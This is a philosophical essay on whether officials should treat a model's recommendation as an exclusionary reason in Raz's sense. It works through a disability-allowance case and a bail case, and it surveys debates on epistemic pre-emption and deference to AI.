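# Deference to Algorithmic Outputs as Exclusionary Reasons in Institutional Decisions

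## Reasons that exclude other reasons

An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and built a theory of authority on it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Legal philosophers use it to explain how a law, an order or a promise can settle a question rather than only add weight to one side. The idea matters to institutions because officials rarely decide on the facts of a case alone. A judge has a statutory minimum sentence, a caseworker has a manual, and many officials now have a model that outputs either a score (a number or risk class) or a recommendation (a named action). An official can weigh any of these alongside other considerations or let it replace her own assessment. The two often look alike from outside, but Raz's theory offers a way to distinguish them.

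### First-order and second-order reasons

A first-order reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, such as a patient's need or a defendant's record. A person who faces several of them ordinarily compares their strength and does what the stronger side supports. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, credits Raz with noticing that people also reason with reasons about other reasons. Raz called these second-order reasons. They are reasons to act on a first-order reason or to refrain from acting on one. Exclusionary reasons are reasons to refrain, and they remove the first-order reasons within their scope from the decision rather than outweighing them.

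One of Raz's examples is an investor, Ann. Late one evening a friend offers her a complicated investment, and the offer lapses at midnight. A couple of hours' work would show whether the deal is good, but Ann has had a long and upsetting day and does not trust her judgement. She turns the offer down without concluding that the investment is bad. Her tiredness has no bearing on the investment's merits, but it is a reason not to act on any view of them she might form that evening.

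In another example, an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to seize a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives good reasons. Jeremy grants that the friend may be right but says it makes no difference, since a subordinate is not supposed to act on his own view of whether an order is wise. Raz thought we would misdescribe Jeremy if we said he regarded the order as merely a very strong reason. Perry recounts that Raz also considered the superior's reaction. If a soldier disobeys and turns out to have been right on the merits, his superior feels torn, because the soldier did the right thing but was not entitled to do it.

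Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* uses Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the son's interests. The promise excludes cost, social justice and the neighbours' opinions. Suppose that all the reasons together favour a state school, while the boy's interests favour a private one. "Ought" then has two senses. Colin ought to choose the state school on the balance of first-order reasons, but given his promise, he ought to choose the private one, all things considered. The excluded reasons are still good reasons, and Colin can sensibly regret what he gave up. A judge who has to impose a minimum sentence on a defendant who deserves leniency is in the same position.

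Whiting's *Against Second-Order Reasons* compares exclusion with two more familiar ways in which one reason can defeat another, outweighing and undercutting. Suppose Kelly has promised to meet Dave at the pub on the night when a film she likes is showing. If the promise outweighs the film, the film is still a reason to go to the cinema, but a weaker one than the promise is to go to the pub. If Dave releases her, the release undercuts the promise, which no longer gives her a reason to go to the pub. An excluded reason, like an outweighed one, keeps its weight, so regret still makes sense. But unlike outweighing and undercutting, exclusion does not change the balance of first-order reasons, because an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on that balance.

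Every exclusionary reason has a scope, the range of reasons it excludes. Colin's promise excludes no facts about his son's needs. Jeremy admits that he should refuse an order to commit an atrocity, so the order to take the van excludes his doubts about its usefulness but not every moral objection he could have. Within its scope, an exclusionary reason prevails over first-order reasons whatever their strength, though other second-order reasons can defeat it. It also lapses when its conditions fail. If Ann could sleep first, or ask an alert partner to read the papers, she would have no reason to ignore the merits. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, examines the idea outside the law, as a way of explaining how obligations differ from ordinary reasons. According to Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, Heuer ties the force and scope of an exclusion to the reason it protects,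 so a trivial promise would presumably exclude less than a grave one.

As well as excluding other reasons, an order gives Jeremy a reason to take the van that has nothing to do with any merit in taking vans. Raz calls such a reason content-independent, meaning that it comes from who or what issued the directive. It would still hold if the directive had been different and, within limits, even if it had required the opposite. In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd gives the example of a mother who tells her son to carry an umbrella. Her "Because I told you to" would apply equally if she had told him to wear boots. A content-independent reason for an action, combined with an exclusionary reason not to act on the considerations against it, makes what Raz calls a protected reason.

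### Three theses on authority

Two people who cannot settle a dispute may agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The arbitrator must base the decision on the reasons that bear on the dispute, and the parties must then follow it without reopening the dispute. If either party could refuse whenever she thought the decision mistaken, arbitration would be pointless, since they went to the arbitrator because their own judgements conflicted.

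Raz generalised this into three theses. The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive gives those people a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The normal justification thesis explains why they should treat directives this way. In the normal case, one person has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

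The theses depend on each other. The arbitrator has already weighed the parties' reasons, so a party who adds those reasons to the arbitrator's decision counts them twice. And since the point of accepting the decision is to do better than one would alone, going back to one's own view defeats the purpose. Suppose an authority gets a yes-or-no question right in 80 cases out of 100, and the person subject to it gets 60 right. If she follows the directive only when she agrees with it, she is always acting on her own judgement and still gets 60 right. She gets 80 right only if she also follows it when she disagrees.

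That argument concerns a policy across many cases, and it leaves open that she may be able to identify a class of cases in which she does better than the authority. Raz allowed for this in several ways. He treated authority as piecemeal, so someone with wide and reliable knowledge of cars may owe the government no deference about whether his own car is roadworthy. He also held that people had better decide some matters for themselves, even if they decide worse. And *The Morality of Freedom* distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. The total of a long column of figures may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing unless they redo the sum, while a tiny mistake can be obvious, as when the total is a whole number although exactly one of the figures has a decimal fraction. An authority can therefore fail to bind its subjects when it is clearly mistaken, without their being entitled to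 redo every sum to look for great mistakes. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz later modified parts of the account and restated its problem as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Whether a model could ever have the arbitrator's role is a separate question.

### One recommendation and three officers

Mr Hale claims a disability allowance, and a model recommends refusing it. In his file, a doctor's letter about back pain and a record of two failed attempts to return to work favour granting the claim, while a long gap in treatment favours refusing it. Three officers, Asha, Ben and Clara, look at the same claim.

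Asha treats the recommendation as evidence. It gives her a reason to believe that there are grounds for refusal, perhaps in patterns across thousands of earlier claims, but only those grounds could justify refusing. She therefore wants to know how often the model is right and what data it used. Ben treats the recommendation as a very heavy reason in itself, because he thinks the fact that his department issued it deserves a great deal of respect. He gives the reasons for a grant a weight of 4, the other reasons for refusal 3 and the recommendation 5, so he refuses by 8 to 4. Clara takes the recommendation as a reason to refuse and also as an exclusionary reason that covers everything about Hale's health and capacity for work, so she does not weigh the doctor's letter at all. Administrative law often forbids an official to treat a written policy in this way. Hurd would describe the recommendation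 as having theoretical authority for Asha, influential authority for Ben and practical authority for Clara. Her everyday models of the three are advice, a request and a command.

| What happens | Asha (evidence) | Ben (very heavy reason) | Clara (exclusionary reason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file as a whole supports refusal | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The file leans slightly towards a grant | Refuses if the model's record is good enough to change her view | Refuses | Refuses |
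| The file leans towards a grant, and the model turns out to have used another person's earnings | Drops the recommendation and grants | Still counts it, because the department issued it, and refuses | Refuses, unless an error of this kind ends the recommendation's force |
| A new hospital report shows that Hale cannot work | Grants | Grants | Refuses |
| The department authorised the model for new claims only, and Hale's is a renewal | May still learn something from the output | Decides without it | Decides without it, on the merits |

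When the file supports refusal anyway, all three make the same decision. A count of how often officials agree with a model therefore cannot show whether they defer to it. Deference means acting on an output in place of one's own assessment of the case, and only Clara does that. Asha and Ben weigh the output as one consideration among others.

Ben and Clara do respond differently to the hospital report. If it adds 6 units in favour of a grant, Ben's scale moves to 10 against 8 and he overrides the recommendation. Clara refuses whether the report adds 6 units or 60, because Hale's health lies within the range that she excludes. Adams observes the same thing about marking. A teacher's feelings about a student have no place in the grade, and stronger feelings would not justify changing it even slightly. This gives a test for real offices. If no new fact within the excluded range, however strong,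 would change the decision, the official is treating the output as an exclusionary reason. Otherwise, the official is weighing the output against other reasons, however much it counts.

The new fact used in the test should concern the claimant, since a discovery about the model's data, like the earnings mix-up, undercuts the recommendation and so tests something else. The fact also has to be strong, because an officer who gives the recommendation heavy weight will refuse on a weak fact just as an officer who excludes other reasons will. An officer who never opens the file will look like Clara without having excluded anything. Fear can mislead an observer too. If managers reprimand officers who override, Ben has a further reason to refuse, but, as Moore explains, Raz held that a threat creates a new reason for action without excluding any. A frightened officer is still weighing reasons, so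 a strong enough fact will move him, though it may have to be very strong.

Clara's position is also awkward on Raz's own terms if the hospital report is private information, meaning a fact that she knows and the model did not use. Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons the authority was required to base it on. A model that produced its recommendation before the report existed could not have used the report, so it is hard to see how the recommendation could replace the report as a reason.

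### Acting on a reason and thinking about it

Clara may still read the hospital report. She may even write in her notes that Hale plainly qualifies, and then refuse. Raz insisted that a person can accept authority and still form her own view, as long as she does not act on it. Moore distinguishes three ways an exclusionary reason might exclude a consideration. It might exclude it as a motive for the act, strip it of its power to make the act right, or keep it out of the decision-maker's thoughts. Raz consistently held the first view. He thought the third obviously wrong, since a person may go through the excluded arguments for amusement, so long as she does not trust the result enough to act on it.

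Hurd doubts that the distinction between acting on a reason and considering it holds in practice. She collects passages in which Raz himself writes of authorities pre-empting a person's judgement, and she argues that a ban on acting on certain reasons soon becomes a ban on considering them. This is because deliberation that can change nothing wastes effort, and because people do not choose which of their reasons will move them, so someone who keeps thinking about the excluded ones may end up acting on them. That is a fair prediction for a busy office, but the distinction remains and directly affects what counts as evidence. An official's statement that she considered all the circumstances describes what she thought about but does not show whether her thinking could have changed the outcome. Conversely, an official with four minutes for each file may overlook a fact that she would have been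 willing to act on.

### Is exclusion only a matter of weight?

Perry accepts that there are exclusionary reasons but thinks Raz identified only one kind of second-order reason. On his reading, following an authority in Raz's way is one strategy for people who are uncertain what the reasons require, and other strategies let them continue to consider the underlying reasons. A second-order reason may require someone to give a consideration more or less weight than it seems to her to have. Exclusion is the limiting case, in which the weight is zero. Perry has in mind common-law judges, who follow precedent while still considering the reasons behind it.

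Partial discounting describes many officials better than either Ben's attitude or Clara's. Suppose an officer discounts medical evidence to a tenth of its apparent weight whenever the model recommends refusal. A report that would otherwise weigh 60 then counts for 6, which may still be enough to change the decision. For Clara the multiplier is zero, so no report is enough. Adams concedes that exclusion can come in degrees, so his account also allows partial versions, but the difference the test detects is still the one between a small multiplier and zero. The test's practical weakness is that a multiplier of one in a thousand would look like zero in almost any set of real cases.

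In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people go on following even where an exception would better serve its purpose. The rule's hold is presumptive, so a sufficiently pressing reason can overcome it. Raz can answer that such cases only reveal the limits of a rule's scope, as with Jeremy and the atrocity. The two accounts often fit the same conduct, but they differ when the pressing fact is of the same kind as the excluded ones. On Schauer's view, an extreme medical fact can override the rule because it is extreme, whereas on Raz's view it counts only if the exclusion never covered facts like it. A defender of Raz can also reply that an official who must check how strong each fact is before ignoring it has gone back to weighing, so the rule no longer saves her work or guards against her errors. That reply seems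 too quick, because a glance is often enough to recognise an extraordinary case, and many written rules rely on this in their clauses for exceptional circumstances. Officials probably treat rules as Schauer describes more often than they take Clara's attitude.

### The charge of irrationality

Hurd goes further and denies that anyone can rationally act on an exclusionary reason. She argues that a ban on acting on the reasons against a commanded act is in practice a ban on considering them. The reasons in favour then play no part either, which leaves the subject with one reason, the fact of the command. If that fact alone makes the act rational, then every commanded act is rational, including a kamikaze mission. If it does not, some other reason must make the act rational, and a person who acts solely because of the command is not acting on that reason.

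Defenders of Raz answer that a command suffices only when it comes from a legitimate authority acting within its jurisdiction. First-order reasons determine whether those conditions hold, so the person who obeys still has ordinary reasons for obeying, though indirect ones. Hurd replies that two-tier reasoning has its own difficulties, the hardest being that deference that does better in general still requires the wrong act in some cases. People who cannot reliably identify those cases have good reason to defer every time, but Raz's justification loses much of its force in those cases for people who can. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how often people can recognise such cases when they meet them, which arguments about the concept of a reason cannot settle.

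Hurd also objects to Raz's example of Ann, the tired investor. She says Ann's exhaustion is only evidence that her sums are unreliable. It gives Ann a reason for belief, but what she should do still depends on the balance of first-order reasons. Adams half agrees. He calls Ann's reason circumstantial, because it would vanish if she rested, and he thinks Raz's reliance on such cases has misled the discussion. His own central cases are choices whose character depends on leaving something out. Treating applicants for a public post fairly, for example, partly consists in ignoring their religion, however alert the interviewer is. The same distinction applies to offices that rely on models. If managers want caseworkers to defer to a model because it errs less than they do when tired, the managers' reason resembles Ann's and may come down to evidence. If they want deference so that similar claimants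 are treated alike, they are making a claim about what kind of decision this is.

### Can there be a reason for a reason?

Whiting's case against Raz is more abstract. Reasons are supposed to guide people, so it must be possible to act for any reason there is to act. Whiting argues that second-order reasons fail this condition. In his version of the schooling example, Kelly has promised Dave to choose a school on educational grounds and to leave her career aside. She can choose a school because it teaches philosophy. But Whiting argues that her promise cannot be her reason for choosing on that basis, just as wanting a reward for believing something cannot be her reason for believing it. He adds that second-order reasons are reasons of the wrong kind, like a bribe to believe something, which makes the belief useful to have but does not support it.

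Adams thinks the first of these objections is decisive against Raz's account of exclusion but not against exclusion itself. He drops the talk of motives, pointing out that a promise to collect a friend from the airport creates a duty to turn up and has nothing to do with the driver's state of mind. On his account, an exclusionary reason affects whether another fact counts towards a certain choice at all. His model is the American rule on illegally obtained evidence, under which a jury must ignore a confession that the police extracted in breach of the defendant's rights. The rule disqualifies the confession from the jury's decision without making it less credible.

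That brings exclusion close to undercutting, but Adams distinguishes the two by where the defeating fact lies. If something in a hamburger is rotten, that fact about the burger undercuts its tastiness as a reason for anyone at the table to eat it. Kelly's vegetarianism is a fact about the choice she is making, and it excludes the tastiness. The burger is as tasty as before, and her companion may eat it for that reason, but making it tastier will not change what Kelly should do.

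Critics object that no rule can cancel a moral reason. Consider a driver who sees an injured animal beside a motorway where stopping is illegal. The danger of stopping may outweigh the animal's suffering, but the critics argue that a statute cannot make the suffering irrelevant. Adams answers that morality leaves much for institutions to settle. It requires some rule about which side of the road to use, but not a particular side, and it lets roles such as teacher or juror limit the reasons their holders may act on. This answer works well for conventions and roles but is less convincing about the animal, whose claim on the driver does not depend on any institution.

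Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that such reasons have no function in deliberation under objective norms of practical reasoning. If he is right, Clara reasons badly, but she still reasons differently from Ben, and Hale still doesn't receive his allowance. Raz, whom Moore quotes on this point, described part of his task as charting the concepts people use when they reason, whether or not their conclusions are true, and the test for exclusion requires only that.

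### Exclusion in default logic

The logician John Horty formalizes exclusion in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). Whiting remarks that Horty misreads Raz by turning exclusion into a form of undercutting, though he allows that Horty may be right about the examples. Horty represents a reason as a default rule, X → Y, which means that the fact X supports the conclusion Y unless something defeats it. A theory consists of a set of facts W, a set of defaults, and a priority ordering < on the defaults. For any set S of defaults that a reasoner might accept, a default is triggered if W and the conclusions of S together entail its premise. A triggered default is binding if W and the conclusions of S do not contradict it and no triggered default of higher priority contradicts it. S is stable when it contains exactly the defaults that are binding given S.

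Ben's view of Hale's claim, with "grant" and "refuse" as incompatible conclusions, needs three defaults:

- d1: doctor's letter → grant
- d2: recommendation → refuse
- d3: hospital report → grant
- priorities: d1 < d2 < d3

Before the report arrives, d2 prevails over d1 and Ben refuses. Once it arrives, the stable set is {d3} and he grants. (Priorities rank reasons without adding them up, so this is coarser than his arithmetic.) For Clara, Horty's method adds a predicate, Out, that marks a default as excluded, and one more rule:

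- d4: recommendation → Out(d1) and Out(d3)

It also requires, for a default to count as triggered, that W and the conclusions of S do not entail that the default is out. The stable set is now {d2, d4}, and Clara refuses. Raising the priority of d3 makes no difference, because priorities matter only between triggered defaults and d3 is not triggered. An exclusion can itself be removed. If a manager orders a full reassessment, a fifth default, order → Out(d4), removes the exclusion. The hospital report then counts again with its original priority, and Hale gets his allowance.

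## Whether a model's output can replace an official's judgement

The recommendation in Mr Hale's file combines a judgement about him with a decision about his allowance, and an official can defer on the judgement without deferring on the decision. In a detention case, for example, a model might rate a man awaiting a hearing as high risk, meaning that he will probably fail to appear. The officer may accept the rating entirely and drop her own impression of him, but she still has to decide whether to detain him. That depends on what detention would do to his children, whether he could report to a police station every week instead, and how many needless detentions her office will accept to prevent one missed hearing, none of which the rating covers. She might also defer only on the decision, detaining him because her instructions require it for everyone with that rating, even though she thinks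 the model is wrong about him.

Philosophers call authority over belief epistemic or theoretical, and authority over action practical. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the field, cites McMyler's observation that people can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right thing, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. Some authority is mixed, like that of a fire chief, who gives orders but holds the post because of what she knows about fires. A model that outputs a risk score could have epistemic authority at most. If a model outputs "detain", someone has already answered the practical question of whom to detain, usually by choosing a threshold.

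Users can also decide how to act on a prediction without noticing that the decision is their own. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes the Opioid Risk Tool, a 2005 questionnaire with ten scorable items that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids. Webster, who created it, intended a high score to prompt closer observation during treatment, but doctors have used high scores to refuse or withdraw treatment. The prediction is the same in both uses and gives no reason to choose refusal over observation.

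### Replacing one's reasons for belief

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's pre-emption thesis to belief. She holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Jäger divides the view into two demands, that I adopt the authority's belief, or her degree of confidence, wherever it differs from mine, and that I base my belief only on her holding it. I may still remember and think about my old reasons, but they no longer support what I believe.

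Zagzebski supports this mainly with the track-record argument, which she takes from Raz. The earlier example of an authority who is right in 80 cases out of 100 was based on the same argument. Someone who mixes their own views with the authority's risks losing some of the authority's accuracy. But the authority must be substantially more accurate than that person to begin with. Jäger notes that a person who is right 80% of the time would not ordinarily count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

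Critics reply that authorities do not know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. Bocheński worked out a route at 9,500 feet, but his instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet and set off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him, though the story suggests that his own reasons were good and that the instructor had not known them. A learner who knows that his reasons are better than the authority's is worse off if he replaces them.

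Constantin and Grundmann (2020) defend pre-emption by limiting its range. They think an authority will normally have considered a layperson's reasons already. But if the layperson's method of settling a question is at least as good as the authority's, they say, the question is outside the authority's domain. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but someone looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. She may trust her eyes without making an exception to pre-emption. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose his authority if she looked up and did see the comet, so a successful prediction would discredit him. Constantin and Grundmann could perhaps accept this, since anyone who has seen the comet no longer needs an astronomer to tell her about it. The larger difficulty is that she must judge for herself whether she has a better method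 before she can defer, as Clara must when the hospital report arrives.

Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), concludes that nobody should ever believe pre-emptively, although she also rejects a general policy of adding an authority's reasons to one's own. In later work she considers people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They will conscientiously choose their authorities from that community, and once they have replaced their own reasons, they have little left to correct the beliefs they acquire. Jäger answers that this objection affects only theories on which someone becomes an authority because others believe she is one. If an authority must actually be better informed, a racist preacher does not qualify. Jäger admits that people will still choose badly. Officials do not even choose, since their department buys the model, and a caseworker who has set aside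 her own evidence is poorly placed to discover that the model is bad.

Dormandy objects to the second demand, about what a belief rests on. She argues that a claim is more probable given both an authority's belief in it and one's own separate reason for it than given the authority's belief alone, so a person who agrees with the authority and then discards her own reason gives up support that she had. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, adds that a good authority often does something other than supply beliefs. His "Socratic" authority helps people see how much their own reasons count for. A good teacher or a patient senior colleague can do this, but a model that returns only a number cannot.

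### Artificial authorities

Whether a model can be an authority depends partly on how authority is defined. Many philosophers hold that an authority has beliefs and passes them on by testimony, and present-day models probably do neither. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) starts from deference instead. Hauswald finds that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or do not testify, and he revises the concept of authority so that it can include AI systems alongside human experts. Bell doubts that this revision helps anyone decide when to rely on a model. He would rather treat the human testifier as an analogy for the model, as scientists use analogies, and keep track of where the likeness fails.

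Ferrario and colleagues argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high accuracy does not make a model an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. However, a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. An officer in that position would be part of the authority that other people defer to. She could hardly be part of it while contributing nothing, so the account gives her a reason to keep judging. But it does not defeat the track-record argument, which relies only on success rates. For example, a nurse checking for fever does better to rely on a thermometer than on her hand, even though the thermometer has no understanding of fever.

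Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems could be authorities and asks how people should treat their outputs. One answer, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a recognised artificial authority, within its domain, should replace the user's independent reasons for or against a proposition. He prefers total evidence deference, in which the user treats the output as a contributory reason and combines it with her own. He thinks the standard objections to pre-emption apply with more force to AI. A system's good record encourages users to assume that it has already taken account of whatever they know. The system also shows no hesitation or muddled reasoning that might warn them. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasoning in return.

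His rule for applying the total evidence view tells the user to withhold or revisit deference in any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or artificial authority disagrees.
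- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The officer defers unless one of the four conditions holds, which makes the rule more like pre-emption than the definition suggests. If she were weighing the rating against her ordinary doubts, enough of them would eventually change her mind, but under the rule they change nothing. In Raz's terms, the rule excludes ordinary reasons, and its scope is limited to cases where none of the four conditions holds. Lange therefore disagrees less in practice with Constantin and Grundmann than their labels imply. Both accounts leave the user to recognise when she has something that the authority lacks. Lange also thinks that few current systems would qualify for such deference, and he names validated medical imaging tools with narrow tasks as the nearest examples.

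### What an official's own knowledge is worth

An invented example shows how much that ability matters. A model is right in 90% of cases, and an official is right in 75% of ordinary cases. In the other 5% of all cases, she has private information that makes her 99% reliable. Assume for now that the model is still right in 90% of those. If she relies on her own judgement there and follows the model everywhere else, she gains 0.05 × (99 − 90) = 0.45 percentage points over always following the model. But she may mistake an ordinary hunch for private information. Each 1% of all cases in which she does so lowers her accuracy by 0.01 × (90 − 75) = 0.15 points. The gain disappears when her mistakes reach 0.45 ÷ 0.15 = 3% of all cases.

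| How the official uses her own judgement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| In every case | 76.20% |
| Never | 90.00% |
| Only in the 5% where she has private information | 90.45% |
| In that 5% and in another 3% on hunches | 90.00% |
| In that 5% and in another 10% on hunches | 88.95% |

These figures give some support to exclusion. The official can add less than half a point at best, and she can easily lose that gain. If nobody can teach her to tell a fact from a hunch, her department will make fewer mistakes by forbidding her to depart from the model.

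But complete exclusion loses 45 correct decisions in every 10,000. The official will make more correct decisions than she would by always following the model as long as more than five in every eight cases in which she trusts her own judgement involve a real fact. The 90% accuracy assumed for the model may also be much too high for cases like Hale's, because the model has never seen the report showing that he cannot work. If it were right in only 60% of the special cases, her gain would be 1.95 percentage points, and she could mistake hunches for facts in up to 13% of all cases before her errors cancelled it. The figures therefore support a rule that excludes hunches and admits documented facts of specified kinds, because an official can recognise a new hospital report without first estimating how much it should count. The records of bail judges in Kentucky provide some evidence of how well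 real officials make this distinction.

Anyone who audits overrides needs to interpret the 3% carefully, because it covers every case in which the official relies on a hunch, including those in which the hunch agrees with the model. If her errors and the model's are independent and the question has two answers, she will depart from the output in 30% of her hunch cases and in about 11% of the cases where she has private information. At the break-even point, roughly 0.9% of all decisions are overrides based on hunches and 0.54% are overrides based on real facts. Most of her overrides therefore have no good basis, but her discretion does no net harm, because a well-founded override gains more on average than an unfounded one loses. A finding that most overrides were unfounded would not show that the office should abolish them.

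The model's track record shows that an official should usually follow it, but does not show, without a further argument, that she should discard her own reasons. On the same assumptions, if both answers are initially equally likely, the model's answer has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour and the official's ordinary opinion has odds of 3 to 1. If they disagree, the odds still favour the model's answer by 3 to 1, so an official who weighs correctly never departs from it on a hunch. If they agree, the odds rise to 27 to 1. Without private information, she therefore makes the same decisions as someone who has replaced her own reasons, but she also knows which cases are doubtful and deserve a second look. When she has private information, the odds of 99 to 1 for her answer outweigh the model's 9 to 1, and she rightly overrides it. Correct weighing thus produces the best row in the table.

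A further argument is that people weigh evidence badly. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared an equation's predictions of 162 college students' first-quarter grades with those of university counsellors. The equation used only school rank and an aptitude score, while the counsellors also had interviews and several more tests. The equation did slightly better. School rank and aptitude accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' actual grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* explains that the counsellors gave those two measures too much weight and made no systematic use of their other information. One small study of student grades cannot establish that the same holds for decisions about benefits or detention, but the chapter cites similar results from healthcare, employment and the prediction of reoffending.

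### Facts that the model may already have used

Even an official with perfect judgement cannot know how to weigh a model's output without knowing which facts it already reflects. In the case of the man awaiting a hearing, suppose the officer knows that he has missed two earlier ones, and that this doubles the odds that he will fail to appear, whatever else is true of him. The model puts those odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. If it used his court record, the figure already reflects the missed hearings, and she should leave it alone. If it had no access to the record, she should raise the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The file and the output are the same in both cases, so an officer who isn't told which facts the model used cannot tell whether raising the odds would count the missed hearings twice or correct for their omission.

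Jäger doubts that double counting is a serious problem between people. He says that my reason *r* is different from the fact that an authority believes *p* partly because of *r*, and he sees no reason why I could not rationally add the two. He is right that they differ, but adding them can still lead to error. A well-calibrated score that has made full use of the missed hearings remains correct for someone whom the officer knows to have missed them. Dormandy's inequality has the same weakness. As Jäger reports it, she requires the two reasons to be consistent and logically independent, and neither to lower the other's probability. But *r* must also still bear on *p* once *a* is known. An officer can ask a human expert whether they allowed for the missed hearings.

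*Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that decision-makers cannot give a prediction the right weight without knowing the reasons for it, and that putting a human at the end of the process does not fix this. For predictions about anything other than a person's future conduct, such as whether a treatment will work, the chapter recommends a statistical test. Under this test, officials should follow a tool consistently if it is at least as accurate as unaided people and distributes its errors no worse. Otherwise, they should not use it. The chapter's example is TrueAllele, a proprietary program that analyses mixed DNA samples. In *Commonwealth v Foley*, a murder case, the appeal court held that scientists could validate the program without seeing its source code. The jury could accept the program's answer about the DNA instead of forming its own view, but it still had to decide whether the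 defendant was guilty.

This choice between following a tool and abandoning it seems too stark. A tool can be better than officials overall but worse in a class of cases they can identify, as in the invented example. A department can then gain by letting officials decide those cases themselves. But the chapter is right that an official cannot correct opaque predictions case by case if she has no idea where they go wrong.

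The chapter applies a different test to predictions of what a person will do. They must be accurate, but they must also rest only on the person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could have such consequences. Otherwise, the prediction should receive no weight. A risk score that depends on whether someone's parents separated fails this test, however accurate it is, so the official has a reason to exclude the output itself.

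To apply that condition, someone has to find out which facts affect the prediction. One way is to change the inputs one at a time and see whether the output changes, which requires no access to the program's internal workings. The officer could use the same method to find out whether the missed hearings had already affected the score. A fact may affect the prediction even if it is not on the list of inputs. For example, a model with no information about homelessness may still infer much of it from frequent changes of address. Lange's condition about novel evidence allows for some of this uncertainty, since it requires only that the system plausibly did not consider the user's reason. But an official who has only the score can do little more than guess whether even this weaker requirement is met.

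### Where the exclusion comes from

So far the argument has concerned what the officer should believe. Suppose now that her department instructs staff to detain everyone the model rates as high risk, whatever their family circumstances. The instruction, rather than the model, excludes those circumstances from her decision. If the department withdraws the instruction but keeps the model, the officer still sees the same rating, but it is now only evidence, and she may act on the needs of the man's children. If the department instead keeps the instruction and installs an older, less accurate model, her orders stay the same. The reason the instruction gives her is content-independent, since she would have had an equally good reason to release the man if the rating had been low and the instruction had required release.

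Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, imagine a city that replaces the timer controlling a junction's traffic lights with a learning algorithm, which gives a longer green light to whichever road is likely to be busier. A driver who meets a red light has the same reason to stop as before, and must still stop when the junction is empty. The law gives the red light its force, and neither the timer nor the algorithm has authority over him. Endicott and Yeung see nothing wrong with the change, because the community needs no reasoned decision about which lane should have a green light at a given moment.

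The model is still relevant to the exclusion, though. An officer who knows that she makes more mistakes than the model has some reason not to trust her own estimate of risk, even if nobody has instructed her. Her reason resembles Ann's for not trusting her late-night view of the investment. It comes from comparing the officer's record of accuracy with the model's, and it applies only to the question those records cover. The model's success at predicting missed hearings gives her no reason to leave the man's children out of her decision, because it predicts nothing about them.

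The department's instruction excludes the officer's own judgement, but any justification for it depends partly on the model's accuracy. Raz's normal justification thesis requires that officers do better by following the instruction than by judging for themselves. If the model is too inaccurate for that, the department can't justify the instruction in this way, though it is still an order and an officer may still lose her job for disobeying it.

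It is also unclear which reasons such an instruction can replace. Raz's arbitrator hears both parties before deciding. The department weighed reasons for and against a general policy, and the model processed some facts about this man, but perhaps nobody has considered his children. The department can forbid the officer to act on their needs, but it cannot claim to have taken those needs into account on her behalf unless it thought about families when it adopted the policy.

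The answer also depends on the department's legal powers. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, imagine an administrator whose legal duty is to assess how dangerous a person is before deciding on bail. If the law does not mention machine learning, she can explain why her office set up a model, but she will struggle to explain how its output fulfilled her duty towards this particular person. If the law expressly allows or requires the model, the explanation is easy. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call their analysis short and inconclusive, but it fits the view that institutions create the exclusion, because a legislature, unlike a more accurate model, can change what an official has to answer for.

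### Owning the reasons for a decision

Even a clear legal instruction may not be enough, because officials arguably must be able to defend their decisions as their own. Endicott and Yeung base this on what they call the principle of public agency, which requires a community to act through officials and institutions that are capable of reasoned action and can answer for it. They imagine a senior tribunal with a long backlog. It could delegate simple cases to a junior tribunal of newly qualified solicitors, or it could give binding force to a program that predicts how the senior tribunal would decide. Endicott and Yeung accept the solicitors and reject the program, even though the solicitors would sometimes reach different results from their seniors and the program, by assumption, never would. Their reason is that the solicitors would listen to arguments and assess them under the law, whereas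 the program would only match patterns in earlier cases. An account of how the program's inputs produced an output would explain the result, but it would not be anyone's reason for deciding that way.

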